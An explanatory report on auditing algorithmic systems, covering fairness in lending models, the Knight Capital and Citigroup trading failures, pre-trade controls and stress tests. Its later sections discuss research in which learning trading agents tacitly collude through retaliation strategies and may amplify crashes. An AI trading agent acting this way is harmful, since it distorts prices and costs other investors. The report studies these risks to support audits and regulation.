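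Upstart's method is better for detecting whether a fairer model performs worse than the existing one, because variation that affects both models cancels out. But it doesn't show whether the loss in performance matters. With enough data, Upstart could detect a trivial difference, and the existing model has an advantage because Upstart built it to score well on the measure used in the comparison. Relman Colfax warned that a lender insisting on equal performance would rarely adopt a fairer model, and that its testing could become "window-dressing".

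The firm's own standard is also hard to defend as a general rule. Its margin was 10 points when the firm divided the data into five parts, but would have been about 5 points with fifteen parts, though the firm thought 5 was probably too narrow. The accuracy a lender must give up shouldn't depend on how a tester divides the data, or be larger just because the data are noisy.

A better threshold would come from how the lender treats changes in accuracy when fairness isn't at stake. Relman Colfax noted that some lenders keep using a model until a measure of its accuracy falls by more than 5%. Those lenders would struggle to argue that a smaller drop is unacceptable in a fairer model. Upstart generally replaces its model only for an improvement of at least one point, which suggests that it could ignore a smaller drop but might reasonably care about a drop of 4.8 points. Upstart also argued that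 its investors are unusually sensitive to accuracy. An auditor could ask for evidence of that and require the lender to set a limit, measured in expected losses, before the search for a fairer model begins.

The dispute was never tested in practice. Upstart updated its model before Relman Colfax finished the analysis, so the firm recommended its method for future versions instead of recommending Model 2. The firm had not checked whether Model 2 would predict risk less accurately for some groups. Upstart said its own approach could reduce disparities substantially, but the firm did not verify this.

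### When only disparate treatment is unlawful

For many American loans, federal regulators no longer require lenders to justify a gap or look for an alternative. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau told Congress in spring 2026 that it was focusing on direct evidence of intentional discrimination, according to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026). A model's outputs rarely contain such evidence, so the lender's internal records matter more.

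Tests for proxies still matter because using a proxy with discriminatory intent remains unlawful. According to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul*, the bureau has also indicated that lenders may continue to test for proxies and monitor outcomes by group. Comparisons of similar applicants, like New York's, also become more useful, especially where staff can overrule the model. Until 2018, underwriters at Earnest could overrule it without a written policy or a consistent record of their reasons. An auditor could look for applicants with the same score and similar finances who received different decisions, and check whether the differences were correlated with race or sex.

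The search for alternatives still matters for mortgages and in states with their own effects test. Mondaq's *Regulation B Rulemaking Finalized* advises lenders not to abandon disparate-impact analysis. But state cases may become harder to bring. Massachusetts, for example, based its claim about college default rates partly on the federal credit act, though it also alleged an unfair practice under state law.

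Lenders also have to consider whether a remedy could itself count as disparate treatment. Reweighing uses each person's group during training, even if the finished model doesn't use it. Upstart uses each college's racial make-up to adjust its data on graduates' incomes, so that colleges with mostly minority students have the same average as other colleges. Removing colleges' default rates from the model would probably be easier to defend, because the lender would then judge every applicant by the same information.

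## What must a trading algorithm withstand, and how is that checked?

A trading algorithm is software that decides at least one detail of an order to buy or sell, such as its price, size or timing. The main property to verify is robustness, which means that the system stays within set limits when its code fails, its data are wrong or the market behaves abnormally. It doesn't have to make money in those conditions, and it may stop trading if it can do so without disrupting the market. For example, an algorithm that loses $1 million on a trade can be robust if its loss limit is $2 million, but one that sends the same order ten times by mistake is not robust, even if the price rises and the firm profits.

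Audits of trading algorithms rarely test for fairness between groups such as men and women. Exchanges generally match orders by price and time of arrival, and an algorithm usually has no information about the person on the other side of the trade. The European Securities and Markets Authority's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) notes that the EU's AI Act classes credit scoring as high-risk but currently leaves out algorithmic trading. Group fairness could matter more for a broker whose software determines how quickly or cheaply it carries out different customers' orders.

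Robustness is also a property of one firm's system, so verifying it does not rule out harm that many systems can cause together, such as the flash crash of 2010 or collusion among learning algorithms.

### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital was an American broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012 a software error led it to lose more than $460 million on trades it made in about 45 minutes. The details come from *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement order by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets.

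Knight's order router split a customer's order, known as the parent, into smaller child orders and sent them to exchanges. The router still contained Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg relied on a counter to stop it once the exchanges had filled the whole parent order. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not test whether Power Peg still worked.

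In late July 2012 Knight installed new code so that its customers could join a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors. The new code was supposed to replace Power Peg, and it reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician copied the code to only seven of the router's eight servers. When the programme began on 1 August, those seven servers handled its orders correctly. On the eighth, the setting switched on Power Peg, which kept sending child orders because it no longer had a working counter.

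The router turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. In 37 stocks, its trades made up more than half the volume while the price moved by more than 10%, so some other investors got worse prices.

| What went wrong | Check that would have caught it |
|---|---|
| Moving the counter left Power Peg unable to stop | Retest old code after changing anything it uses |
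| One server did not receive the new code | Have a second technician compare all eight servers |
| Staff ignored 97 automatic emails about Power Peg, sent before the market opened | Send such errors to the people monitoring the system, as alerts |
| The router sent orders for more shares than customers wanted | Compare orders leaving the router with those entering it, and block any excess |
| Unexplained trades piled up in an account far beyond its limit | Block new orders automatically when the firm reaches a limit |
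| Staff removed the new code from the seven healthy servers, which spread the fault | Write and rehearse a procedure that says when to disconnect |

The fifth check is a pre-trade control, which automatically blocks any order that breaks a limit from reaching the market. Knight had set a $2 million limit for the account where the unexplained trades collected, but nothing happened when the account exceeded it. The unwanted positions came to $6.65 billion. If they grew at a steady rate, they passed $2 million within the first second, and enforcing even a $100 million limit would have stopped the router in about 40 seconds. Senior staff saw the positions growing when the market opened, but their monitoring tool did not display the limits or send alerts, and it lagged when trading was heavy.

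In 2011, Knight's compliance staff listed the firm's existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended, but did not consider what would happen if the router malfunctioned. Starting from a list of controls works well for finding broken ones but poorly for noticing missing ones, so an auditor should start from a list of possible failures and ask what would stop each of them.

Knight also missed a warning. In October 2011 one of its trading desks used leftover test data to quote real prices and lost nearly $7.5 million. The firm fixed that system without asking whether others could send mistaken orders. The following March its chief executive certified that Knight had "processes" to comply with the rules, without noticing that the rules required him to certify that its controls did comply.

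Knight paid a $12 million penalty without admitting or denying the findings, and agreed to hire an independent consultant to review its controls. The SEC (2013) said the case was its first enforcement action under the market access rule. The penalty was less than 3% of what Knight had lost, so fear of a similar loss probably gave trading firms a stronger reason to improve than fear of a fine. But a firm's losses don't include the harm to investors who traded at distorted prices, so regulators can't leave the limits entirely to firms.

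### Citigroup, 2 May 2022

Citigroup's London trading arm had many of the controls that Knight lacked, but had set some of them too loosely. Two British regulators investigated the result, and each published a *Final Notice* (2024). The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) supervises the soundness of banks, and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) supervises how firms behave in markets.

A trader wanted to sell a basket of European shares worth $58 million, but typed 58 million into the box for index units instead of the box for dollars. Each unit was worth about $7,700, so the order came to $444 billion. The trader checked a field that normally showed an order's value. But the feed supplying the index price was down that morning, so the software used −1 as the price and the field showed minus 58 million. The trader had expected to see 58 million and went ahead.

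| Stage | Value of shares |
|---|---|
| Basket the trader entered | $444 billion |
| Stopped by hard blocks | $248 billion |
| Sent on to the electronic trading system | $196 billion |
| Left after that system blocked seven more orders | $189 billion |
| Suspended while the algorithm was trading | $163 billion |
| Sold before the trader cancelled the rest | $1.4 billion |

A hard block stops an order and the trader can't override it, while a soft block is a warning that the trader can dismiss. The order set off 711 warnings of both kinds in one pop-up window that showed 18 lines at a time, and the trader could dismiss the soft ones without scrolling down. Another window then showed the remaining total, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

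Citigroup's New York desk had used a hard block on the total value of a basket since 2013, but the London desk had only a soft block, set at $100 million. The soft block also depended on the missing price feed, so its warning was only that the system could not find the total. The same fault therefore disabled both the trader's own check and the control that should have backed it up.

London did have a hard block on the value of each stock in a basket, but the limit was $2 billion, so a basket of 349 stocks could have reached $698 billion without triggering the block. Citigroup later reduced the limit to $250 million, which would still allow a 349-stock basket of $87 billion, so the desk needed a limit on the total as well. Another control suspended trading in a stock when its price moved too far. Staff had loosened it from 5% to 15% during the March 2020 market turmoil, and nobody reviewed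 it until after the mistaken order.

The monitoring staff did not catch the mistake either. A desk covering for absent colleagues took no action on 284 alerts. A second team's software filtered out most of the warnings, and that team emailed about the problem 20 minutes after the trader had noticed it and cancelled the order.

The order was live for about 15 minutes. The algorithm sold less than 1% of the $189 billion, largely because it was meant to spread its sales over the whole day. Even so, an index of European shares fell just over 4% within five minutes, and Citigroup lost $48 million. The regulators fined the bank a total of £61.6 million.

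The PRA criticised Citigroup for testing its systems one at a time. An auditor could have entered an absurdly large order in a test copy of the whole chain, from the trader's screen to a simulated exchange, then repeated the test with the price feed disconnected. The auditor should also read the record of changes to the limits. Traders on another Citigroup desk changed a maximum order value 985 times in about a year without the approval the bank's policy required.

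### What the rules require firms to verify

The American market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, adopted in 2010, requires brokers with direct access to an exchange to block orders that would take them or a customer past a credit or capital limit, orders of the wrong price or size, and apparent duplicates. The broker must review its controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply. The controls must be "reasonably designed", which lets each firm choose its own limits but also lets the SEC object to failures that the rule doesn't list. For example, the SEC counted Knight's lack of a procedure for installing code as a violation.

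The EU's rules are more detailed. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2016), usually called RTS 6, also still applies in Britain. It requires a firm to:

- test an algorithm before using or substantially updating it, in an environment separate from live trading, and start with limits on what it may trade;
- block orders with extreme prices, values or volumes, cap the number of messages, and disable a strategy after a set number of repeated executions until a named person restarts it;
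- monitor trading in real time, with alerts within five seconds of a problem;
- be able to cancel all its open orders immediately, which the regulation calls "kill functionality";
- assess its own systems and controls every year, including with stress tests.

The stress tests must use twice the highest number of messages and twice the highest trading volume that the firm handled in the previous six months. The threshold is clear, but it depends on how busy those months were. A firm whose peak in a quiet half-year was 10 million messages a day could pass at 20 million and then fail in a crisis that brought 30 million. A better threshold would also account for the busiest day on record.

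High volume is only one kind of stress. Knight's router might well have passed a high-volume test, since it had no difficulty sending millions of orders. RTS 6 also requires firms to test their controls under load, and Knight's monitoring tool, which lagged, might have failed that test.

A firm's risk managers write the yearly assessment and its senior managers approve it. If the firm has internal auditors, they must check it. A small firm without internal auditors could therefore comply even if nobody independent had examined its algorithms.

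### Reviews by supervisors

The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) examined how ten firms that trade with their own money applied RTS 6. The regulator read their latest self-assessments and supporting documents, requested data and held meetings. It found that all ten had adequate pre-trade controls and that self-assessments had improved since its previous review in 2018.

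The testing was less consistent. Some firms simulated many kinds of crises and added new ones as they happened, but others considered only a narrow range of conditions. Firms that bought algorithms from a supplier relied on the supplier's simulations, although RTS 6 leaves the firm fully responsible. Some self-assessments skipped parts of the regulation. At some firms, compliance staff understood the pre-trade controls poorly, which would make it hard for them to challenge a trader who wanted a looser limit. The regulator asked two of the firms to attest formally that they would make progress, according to the FCA's *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025).

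This is reassuring evidence that the controls exist, but weaker evidence that they would work. The FCA does not report running its own tests, and Knight's paperwork had also satisfied its reviewers.

ESMA's February 2026 briefing describes good controls more precisely. It followed a Europe-wide review of pre-trade controls that regulators began after the 2022 flash crash in Nordic markets, which coincided with Citigroup's order. ESMA expects hard blocks that a trader can't avoid by splitting an order. It recommends that dismissing a soft block take some effort, such as retyping the order, which would have given Citigroup's trader another chance to see the mistake. It also expects firms to compare the running total of child orders with the parent order, a check that Knight's router lacked. The briefing is non-binding (ESMA, 2026), so a firm could ignore it and still argue that it complied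 with RTS 6.

### Replaying past markets

A tester can see how an algorithm behaves in a crisis by replaying a period of market stress, such as March 2020. The tester feeds the algorithm the recorded prices and orders in their original sequence and at their original speed, and a simulated exchange responds to the algorithm's orders. The tester then compares the algorithm's largest position, its largest loss and the number of orders it sent with limits set in advance.

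The main weakness of a replay is that the recorded orders don't change in response to the algorithm's trades. Suppose the recording shows buyers for 5,000 shares at $50 and for another 5,000 at $49, and the algorithm sells 10,000. A crude simulator might assume that all the shares sell at $50 and report $500,000. A better one would sell 5,000 at each price and report $495,000. Neither can show whether the buyers at $49 would have withdrawn on seeing such a large sale. The error is small for an algorithm that trades little, but a replay is little help in predicting the price for one that makes up half of all trading in a stock, as Knight's router did in dozens of stocks.

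### Damaging the data and adding load

A stress test can start from the same recording and make the conditions worse. The tester might cut every price by 30% within a minute, insert a zero or negative price, freeze the feed so that it repeats an old price, or remove the feed. The tester should decide beforehand what the system ought to do in each case. For example, if a price is missing, a control that needs it should refuse the order, whereas Citigroup's soft block let the trader continue.

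The tester then increases the number of messages to twice the previous peak, as RTS 6 requires, and preferably keeps increasing it until something fails, to find out how much more the firm's systems can handle. The tester should also measure how quickly the controls respond under this load. Knight's unwanted positions grew by about $2.5 million a second on average, so a block that took ten seconds to respond would have let through about another $25 million.

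### Rehearsing a shutdown

A shutdown drill tests people as well as software. The tester sets up a copy of the trading system with open orders at several simulated exchanges and introduces a fault without telling the staff what it is. The tester then records how long it takes for the first alert to appear, for someone with the authority to stop trading to decide to do so, and for the last exchange to confirm that it has cancelled the firm's orders. According to ESMA, a single decision should be enough to withdraw all of a firm's orders or any subset of them.

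The tester should also check that the system sends no new orders afterwards. Cancelling open orders would not have saved Knight, because its router would have kept sending new ones. Cancellation also does not undo completed trades, so the drill should cover who will sell any unwanted shares and how quickly they can do so without disrupting the market. RTS 6 requires firms to run yearly tests of their plans for disruptive incidents, including their policy on using the kill function.

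Deciding to stop a system is often the hardest part. Knight's staff spent the 45 minutes looking for the cause while the router kept trading, and the firm lost an average of about $10 million a minute. A drill can show whether staff know they may disconnect a system before they understand what is wrong with it.

### Proving that a simple limit holds

Tests cover only the cases that somebody runs, but an auditor can sometimes prove that the software will never exceed a simple limit.

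Suppose a customer wants to buy 1,000 shares. Let F be the number of shares already bought and O the number in open child orders. A gate between the router and the exchanges lets through a new child order for q shares only if F + O + q ≤ 1,000. The claim to prove is that F + O never exceeds 1,000.

The claim is true at the start, when F and O are both zero. After that, three events can affect the total:

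- The router sends a new order. This adds q to O, but the gate allows it only if the new total is at most 1,000.
- An exchange fills an order. The shares move from O to F, and the total stays the same.
- An exchange confirms a cancellation. O falls, and so does the total.

None of these events can take the total above 1,000, so the firm can't buy more than the customer asked for, however many orders a faulty router generates. With this gate in place, Power Peg would not have bought any extra shares.

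The proof applies only if every order goes through the gate and the gate has correct figures for F and O. If each of eight servers had its own gate and kept its own count, together they could buy 8,000 shares. A proof also can't show that a limit is sensible. Citigroup could have proved that no order for a single stock would exceed $2 billion, and most of the mistaken basket might still have gone through.

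### When the algorithm learns

These tests cover the version that the tester ran. If a firm retrains its algorithm every night on the latest market data, a report on Monday's version may not describe Tuesday's, even though nobody has changed the code. RTS 6 requires further testing after substantial changes, and ESMA lists retraining among the changes after which a firm should consider new tests.

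ESMA also warns that small adjustments can add up to a large one that nobody has tested. Suppose a firm retests its algorithm only when an update increases its typical order size by more than 5%. If each nightly update increases it by 1%, no single update triggers a test, but after 60 nights the orders are 82% larger. The firm could avoid this by comparing each version with the last one it tested instead of with the previous night's. The increase would then pass 5% on the fifth night.

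A firm that retrains its algorithm nightly can run the new, fixed version through a standard set of replays and stress tests before the market opens. An algorithm that keeps learning during the day has no fixed version to test, so a tester can instead replay several weeks of data, let the algorithm learn as it goes, and check how it behaves at the end. Because what it learns depends on the data, the tester should repeat this with different weeks, including some with false or manipulated prices.

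Limits outside the algorithm are more dependable, since a gate like the one in the proof works the same way whatever the algorithm has learned. The firm must ensure that learning can't change the limits. ESMA tells firms to consider the risks of AI-generated trading signals when they set their pre-trade controls, but neither RTS 6 nor the directive it supplements mentions AI.

RTS 6 requires compliance staff to have a general understanding of how their firm's trading algorithms work. ESMA infers from this that firms should be able to explain how AI affects the algorithms' decisions. The FCA's review found that compliance staff at some firms did not fully understand the ordinary controls, so explaining the effects of AI would be a lot to ask of them.

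An algorithm can also learn to do something unlawful without breaking a limit. For example, it might learn that placing and quickly cancelling large orders moves prices in its favour, which can be market manipulation even if every order is within the permitted size and the firm loses nothing. The FCA found that some firms looked for misconduct mainly after trading and gave it less attention during testing. This is a particular weakness for a learning algorithm, because its developers may have no reason to look for behaviour they never intended. The tests after each retraining should therefore check for known patterns of manipulation as well as broken limits.

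## Can trading algorithms that each pass an audit still harm the market?

They can, because stability and fair pricing are properties of the whole market. A market is stable if it can absorb a burst of selling without collapsing, and its pricing is fair if prices reflect what traders know about an asset's value. Both depend on how orders from many traders combine, so an auditor can't verify either by examining one firm's system.

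Firms could all pass an audit of the controls that Knight Capital lacked and still together cause a large fall in prices. Suppose 100 firms' algorithms each sell $10 million of shares for every 1% that prices fall, and each $1 billion of selling lowers prices by 0.8%. After a 1% fall, one firm's sales would lower prices by only another 0.008%. But if all 100 firms sell, prices fall another 0.8%, which triggers a further fall of 0.64%, and so on, for a total fall of 1% / (1 − 0.8) = 5%. With 125 firms, each round of selling would be as large as the last, and prices would keep falling until somebody changed their behaviour.

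### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

On 6 May 2010 the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large American companies, fell by nearly 1,000 points within minutes. It soon recovered most of the loss and ended the day down 348 points, according to MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010). Staff of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures, wrote the official account, *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*.

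Regulators concluded that the main trigger of the flash crash was a large sale on a day when the market was already weak and buyers were scarce. To protect a portfolio of shares, a fund manager, widely reported to be Waddell & Reed, sold 75,000 E-mini contracts, which are futures on the S&P 500 share index. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that the contracts were worth about $4.1 billion and that the sale took about 20 minutes.

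WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* explains that the selling algorithm aimed for 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. That rule works only if heavy trading means there are plenty of buyers. But high-frequency traders were buying contracts and quickly selling them to one another. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings. If such trading doubles the volume from 50,000 contracts a minute to 100,000 without bringing in new buyers, the algorithm still doubles its sales from 4,500 to 9,000.

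The futures price began to recover after an automatic control at the exchange paused trading for five seconds. Meanwhile, many automated traders had stopped trading individual shares, and some shares sold for a penny and others for $100,000.

An auditor could have criticised the fund manager's algorithm for having no price limit. The traders who withdrew are harder to fault, because a robust system should stop trading when prices look wrong. Stopping protected each firm, but together the withdrawals left the market short of buyers.

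CME Group (2010), which runs the futures exchange, disputed the emphasis on one seller, pointing out that the 75,000 contracts made up 1.3% of the day's volume and less than 9% of the volume during the sale. The second figure is weak evidence that the sale was harmless, because high-frequency traders had inflated that volume by trading contracts back and forth. Andrei Kirilenko, Albert Kyle and colleagues later found from trading records that high-frequency traders had not changed their pattern of trading when prices fell. In 2015 American prosecutors charged a London trader, Navinder Sarao, with placing deceptive orders that contributed to the crash. The official report had not mentioned him, and researchers disagree about how much his orders mattered.

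### Algorithms that learn not to compete

The selling algorithm of 2010 followed a fixed rule. Algorithms that learn can harm a market in a less visible way, by trading too cautiously on what they know.

In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) simulated a market with a new asset each period, such as an option about to expire. Two speculators know exactly what the asset will be worth at the end of the period. Noise traders buy and sell at random. Other investors ignore news about the asset and buy more when its price is below the long-run average. A market maker sets the price after seeing the total orders from speculators and noise traders, but can't tell the two groups' orders apart.

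The speculators were algorithms that used Q-learning, a basic form of reinforcement learning, which is learning from rewards by trial and error. Each algorithm kept a table of estimated long-run profits for every combination of the last price, the last value, the current value and 15 possible orders. The table had 46,500 entries, and the algorithm updated one after each trade:

new estimate = 0.99 × old estimate + 0.01 × (profit + 0.95 × best estimate for the next situation)

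At first the algorithms mostly chose orders at random, but they increasingly chose the order with the highest estimate. They could not communicate, and the researchers had not programmed them to cooperate.

The researchers compared the algorithms' profits with those of competing speculators and of a cartel that maximises its members' joint profit. The figures below are invented but follow the same logic. The asset normally costs $100 and is about to be worth $112, and the price rises by $1 for every 1,000 contracts the speculators buy.

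| Behaviour | Contracts each buys | Price | Profit for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | 4,000 | $108 | $16,000 |
| Cartel | 3,000 | $106 | $18,000 |
| One speculator breaks ranks | 4,500 and 3,000 | $107.50 | $20,250 and $13,500 |

Under competition, neither speculator can earn more by changing its order alone. If the two form a cartel, they earn more because their smaller orders move the price less, but each can then gain at the other's expense by buying more.

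On a scale from 0 for competition to 1 for a cartel, the algorithms' profits averaged about 0.75 in a market with little random trading. In this example, that would be $17,500 each. Their profits in the simulation were about 10% higher than under competition.

### Two routes to higher profits

How the algorithms reached this result depended on how much prices revealed about their trading. When there was little random trading and many investors ignored news, the algorithms learned a price-trigger strategy, trading cautiously if the last price had moved moderately and aggressively if it had moved a lot. In the example, both would buy 3,000 contracts after a price like $106 but switch to larger orders after one like $108. An algorithm that placed larger orders while the other was still trading cautiously therefore made a quick gain, but both then earned lower profits.

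The algorithms learned this threat by trial and error, without needing to understand it. Early on, large orders did well against a rival choosing at random. Once both algorithms favoured large orders, their profits fell, and so did their estimates of what those orders would earn. Occasional experiments then showed that small orders earned more after moderate price moves. When both algorithms placed small orders, the price again moved moderately, so both continued to place them.

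The researchers tested this explanation by adding unexpected orders to the market. An order equal to 0.25% of a speculator's usual trade produced no reaction on average, but orders of 2.5%, 11.5% and 15% all led to similarly aggressive trading in the next period. When the researchers removed the last price from the algorithms' inputs, the extra profits disappeared. This is strong evidence that the algorithms were using the price to coordinate.

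In noisier markets, or where few investors ignored news, the extra profits came from a learning error. Suppose random buying adds another $10 to the price in the example. A speculator that bought 4,500 contracts while its rival bought 3,000 would lose $24,750, but it would lose only $12,000 if it also bought 3,000. After a large chance loss, the algorithm lowers its estimate of the large order's profit and rarely tries that order again, so the estimate stays too low. A chance gain makes the estimate too high, but the algorithm then keeps placing the order and corrects the mistake. This imbalance lowers the estimates for large orders most, so both algorithms end up placing smaller ones.

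When the researchers forced one algorithm to trade more aggressively in such a market, it earned more that period and the other algorithm did not retaliate. The researchers call this route "artificial stupidity" and the price-trigger strategy "artificial intelligence".

Both routes made prices less informative and reduced liquidity, the market's capacity to absorb orders without large price changes. In the example, the price ends up $6 below the asset's true value under a cartel, compared with $4 under competition. The two routes may need different remedies, because limiting an algorithm's memory could prevent price-trigger strategies, but Dou and colleagues warn that it could worsen the learning error.

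### Is it collusion, and would it happen in a real market?

Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects that collusion means a secret agreement, and that the researchers rule out any agreement or intent. *Market efficiency, informational asymmetry and pseudo-collusion of adaptively learning agents* (2024) more cautiously calls the same result "pseudo-collusive". Brown is right about the ordinary meaning of "collusion", and the objection is especially strong for the learning error, since neither algorithm deters the other from competing. But other investors lose money whether or not the behavior is called collusion.

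It is harder to say whether real algorithms would behave this way. The main version of the simulated market had only two speculators. Real markets have more, and adding speculators to the simulations generally reduced their extra profits. The algorithms also took between 20 million and 50 billion periods to settle down, or about eight months to 1,600 years at one trade a second, and real markets change much faster than that.

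The researchers reply that firms often train algorithms in simulated markets, where millions of trades take little time, before using them in real ones. More advanced algorithms may also need less practice. *Interpreting and Countering Collusion in Deep-Learning Pricing Algorithms* (2023) describes experiments in which modern methods learned to keep retail prices above the competitive level after much less training than Q-learning needs.

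This answers the objection about speed, but only partly answers the one about realism. Algorithms that two firms train separately don't get millions of periods to adapt to each other. Coordination is more plausible if the firms use the same supplier or train against similar simulated rivals. In an earlier version of their paper, Dou and colleagues wrote that using similar algorithms helps collusion but isn't necessary for it. The learning error requires even less contact, because each algorithm could acquire it alone. The study is good evidence that algorithms can learn to compete less, but it can't show how often this happens.

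It also compares collusion with competition between equally well-informed speculators, not with a market that has no such algorithms. *Deep Learning to Trade* (2025) cites evidence that machine learning can make prices more informative by finding information that predicts returns. If nobody else had discovered that the asset in the example was worth $112, a colluding pair that moved the price from $100 to $106 would still have made the price more accurate.

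Later work suggests that more capable algorithms could do more damage. In *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning*, by the same researchers, the algorithms can plan ahead. According to Goldstein's (2026) summary of the results, when many other traders follow price trends, the algorithms push prices up by buying aggressively together, then sell together and cause a crash-like reversal.

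Researchers are also testing traders built on language models. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026) examines whether such traders enforce a cartel. In one simulated auction, language-model traders predicted that recent price changes would continue, and the market showed patterns also seen in experiments with people. Changing the traders' instructions made price bubbles significantly larger or smaller, so an auditor needs to know a trader's instructions as well as its model.

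### The gap in the law

American competition law prohibits agreements to restrain trade, and investigators usually look for communication or shared intent, neither of which the simulated algorithms had. Laws against market manipulation often depend on intent too. For example, the American ban on spoofing applies to orders that a trader places intending to cancel them before anyone accepts.

A rule based on an algorithm's effects would avoid having to find intent in software, but it would be hard to write. The simulated speculators placed only genuine orders, though they bought less than they would have under competition. No trader has a duty to act on everything it knows, and a human trader might hold back for good reasons, such as wanting to limit risk. A regulator could more easily prohibit a firm from knowingly using an algorithm that retaliates against competitors, because tests can detect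 retaliation.

In *Winning at Any Cost*, Schlechtinger, Kosack and colleagues (2021) studied how collusion between algorithms might be detected. They had three learning agents play a modified game of rock, paper, scissors, and found distinct stages in how the agents chose their moves. They suggest that a monitoring system could learn to recognise situations that may lead to collusion, but recognising such stages is much harder in a market with thousands of traders.

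### Auditing a market

An auditor could put several firms' algorithms into the same simulated market. The auditor would add an unexpected order and watch for retaliation, as Dou and colleagues did, to look for a price-trigger strategy. This would miss the learning error, so the auditor should also make one algorithm trade more aggressively and see whether it earns more. If it repeatedly does, its training has probably taught it to undervalue aggressive trading. A firm can run these tests on copies of its own algorithm, but it can't demand its rivals' code, so a regulator or exchange would have to test the firms' algorithms together and protect their trade secrets.

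The auditor should also test whether firms' algorithms make the same mistakes. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) explains that naive traders' orders can produce accurate prices if their errors are independent, but learning agents with similar data or models may share errors. Suppose each of 100 firms places orders that are off by a random amount, with a standard deviation of $10 million. If the errors are independent, they largely cancel, and their total has a standard deviation of $100 million. With a correlation of only 0.1 between firms, it rises to about $330 million, and if all the errors are identical, it reaches $1 billion.

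A regulator could measure how similarly firms' algorithms trade by giving them all the same invented news and prices and comparing their orders. Listing each firm's model suppliers would be cheaper but less reliable, since firms can use the same model in different ways or reach similar strategies with different models.

A system-wide stress test also includes firms' reactions to each other's reactions. The regulator announces a shock, collects each firm's response, works out how those responses would move prices, and asks the firms to respond again. In the example of the 100 firms, the first round would show a fall of 0.8% and the second a fall of 0.64%, which would reveal the spiral. The Bank of England completed such a test with about 50 firms in 2024, but it relied on what firms said they would do. A version for trading algorithms would need to run the software itself.

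Simulations can omit traders or misrepresent them, so regulators also need to monitor the real market. Usually only regulators can see all firms' orders, but analysing the data is slow. For the flash crash, the SEC analysed data on more than 19 billion shares and quotes for over 7,800 securities, according to Euromoney's *CFTC and SEC review the flash crash* (2010). The final report took nearly five months. This kind of monitoring can improve later tests, but it is too slow to stop a crash that lasts minutes.

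### What central banks are doing

In October 2025 Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, told Parliament that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets at the time (Commons, *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*). Parliament's Treasury Committee criticised the Bank for a "wait-and-see" approach. In April 2026 the Bank rejected this criticism and said it was running scenarios and simulations, focusing on herding, where many traders make the same move at once (Insurance Journal, *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System*, 2026).

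By November the warnings were more specific. Hall said that autonomous trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten liquidity (Jakubowski, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*, 2026). The committee's assessment that month considered what happens when many agents respond to similar information (Business Quarter, *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI*, 2026). In the United States, Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr raised a similar concern about traders who rely on a few models trained on overlapping data (EconoTimes, *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs*, 2026). None of these warnings cites a crash that learning algorithms have already caused.

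The Bank is working on its herding simulations with the Bank for International Settlements and Germany's central bank. Its deputy governor Sarah Breeden has also raised the possibility of market-wide kill switches, according to Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns* (2026). The effect of a kill switch would depend heavily on which traders it stops. The five-second pause in 2010 applied to everyone trading the futures contract, which gave buyers time to return. A switch that disconnected only AI traders could remove many buyers while leaving other sellers in the market, so regulators should include the switch in their simulations.

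*Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance* (Brunnermeier, 2026) proposes separating parts of the market so that people could keep trading if AI agents became impossible to understand. This could contain a failure, but only if enough people and money stayed in the human part during normal times. If most trading moved to the AI part because it was cheaper, the human part might have too few buyers when it was needed.

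## Can one list of properties serve every application?

Auditors can use a single list as a reminder of what to consider, but they can't use it to decide which property matters most in a particular application or how good a result has to be. Even detailed frameworks leave both decisions to their users, so two audits that follow the same framework may verify quite different things.

### What a common list is good for

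Specialists tend to look for the failures they know. An engineer who tests trading systems might never ask whether a broker's software gives small customers slower service, and a road safety expert might forget to check whether a car recognises wheelchair users. A common list prompts both questions. It also helps organisations that use AI for many purposes, because their auditors can learn one method.

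US federal agencies are in that position, and the Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits them for Congress. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2021) sets out 31 practices under four headings: governance, data, performance and monitoring. Each practice comes with questions to ask and evidence to collect. Under monitoring, for example, an agency should decide how much drift (change in the incoming data or in the model's behaviour) it will accept, and under what conditions, if any, it may expand the system beyond its current use. An auditor reads the agency's plans and test results, interviews the staff responsible, and may run test cases through the model.

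Nearly all of this would make sense for a car, a credit model or a trading algorithm. The framework is less definite about which metrics to use. Agencies should use metrics that are "precise, consistent, and reproducible", and GAO accepts that some will be specific to finance, autonomous vehicles or another domain. The auditor asks which metrics the agency chose, who developed them and why. The agency must also look for bias, for instance by testing accuracy for each demographic group. But the lender in the earlier example could produce a precise and reproducible figure showing that its refusals were equally reliable for both groups. The framework gives no firm rule for whether that figure matters more than the share of good payers the lender refused.

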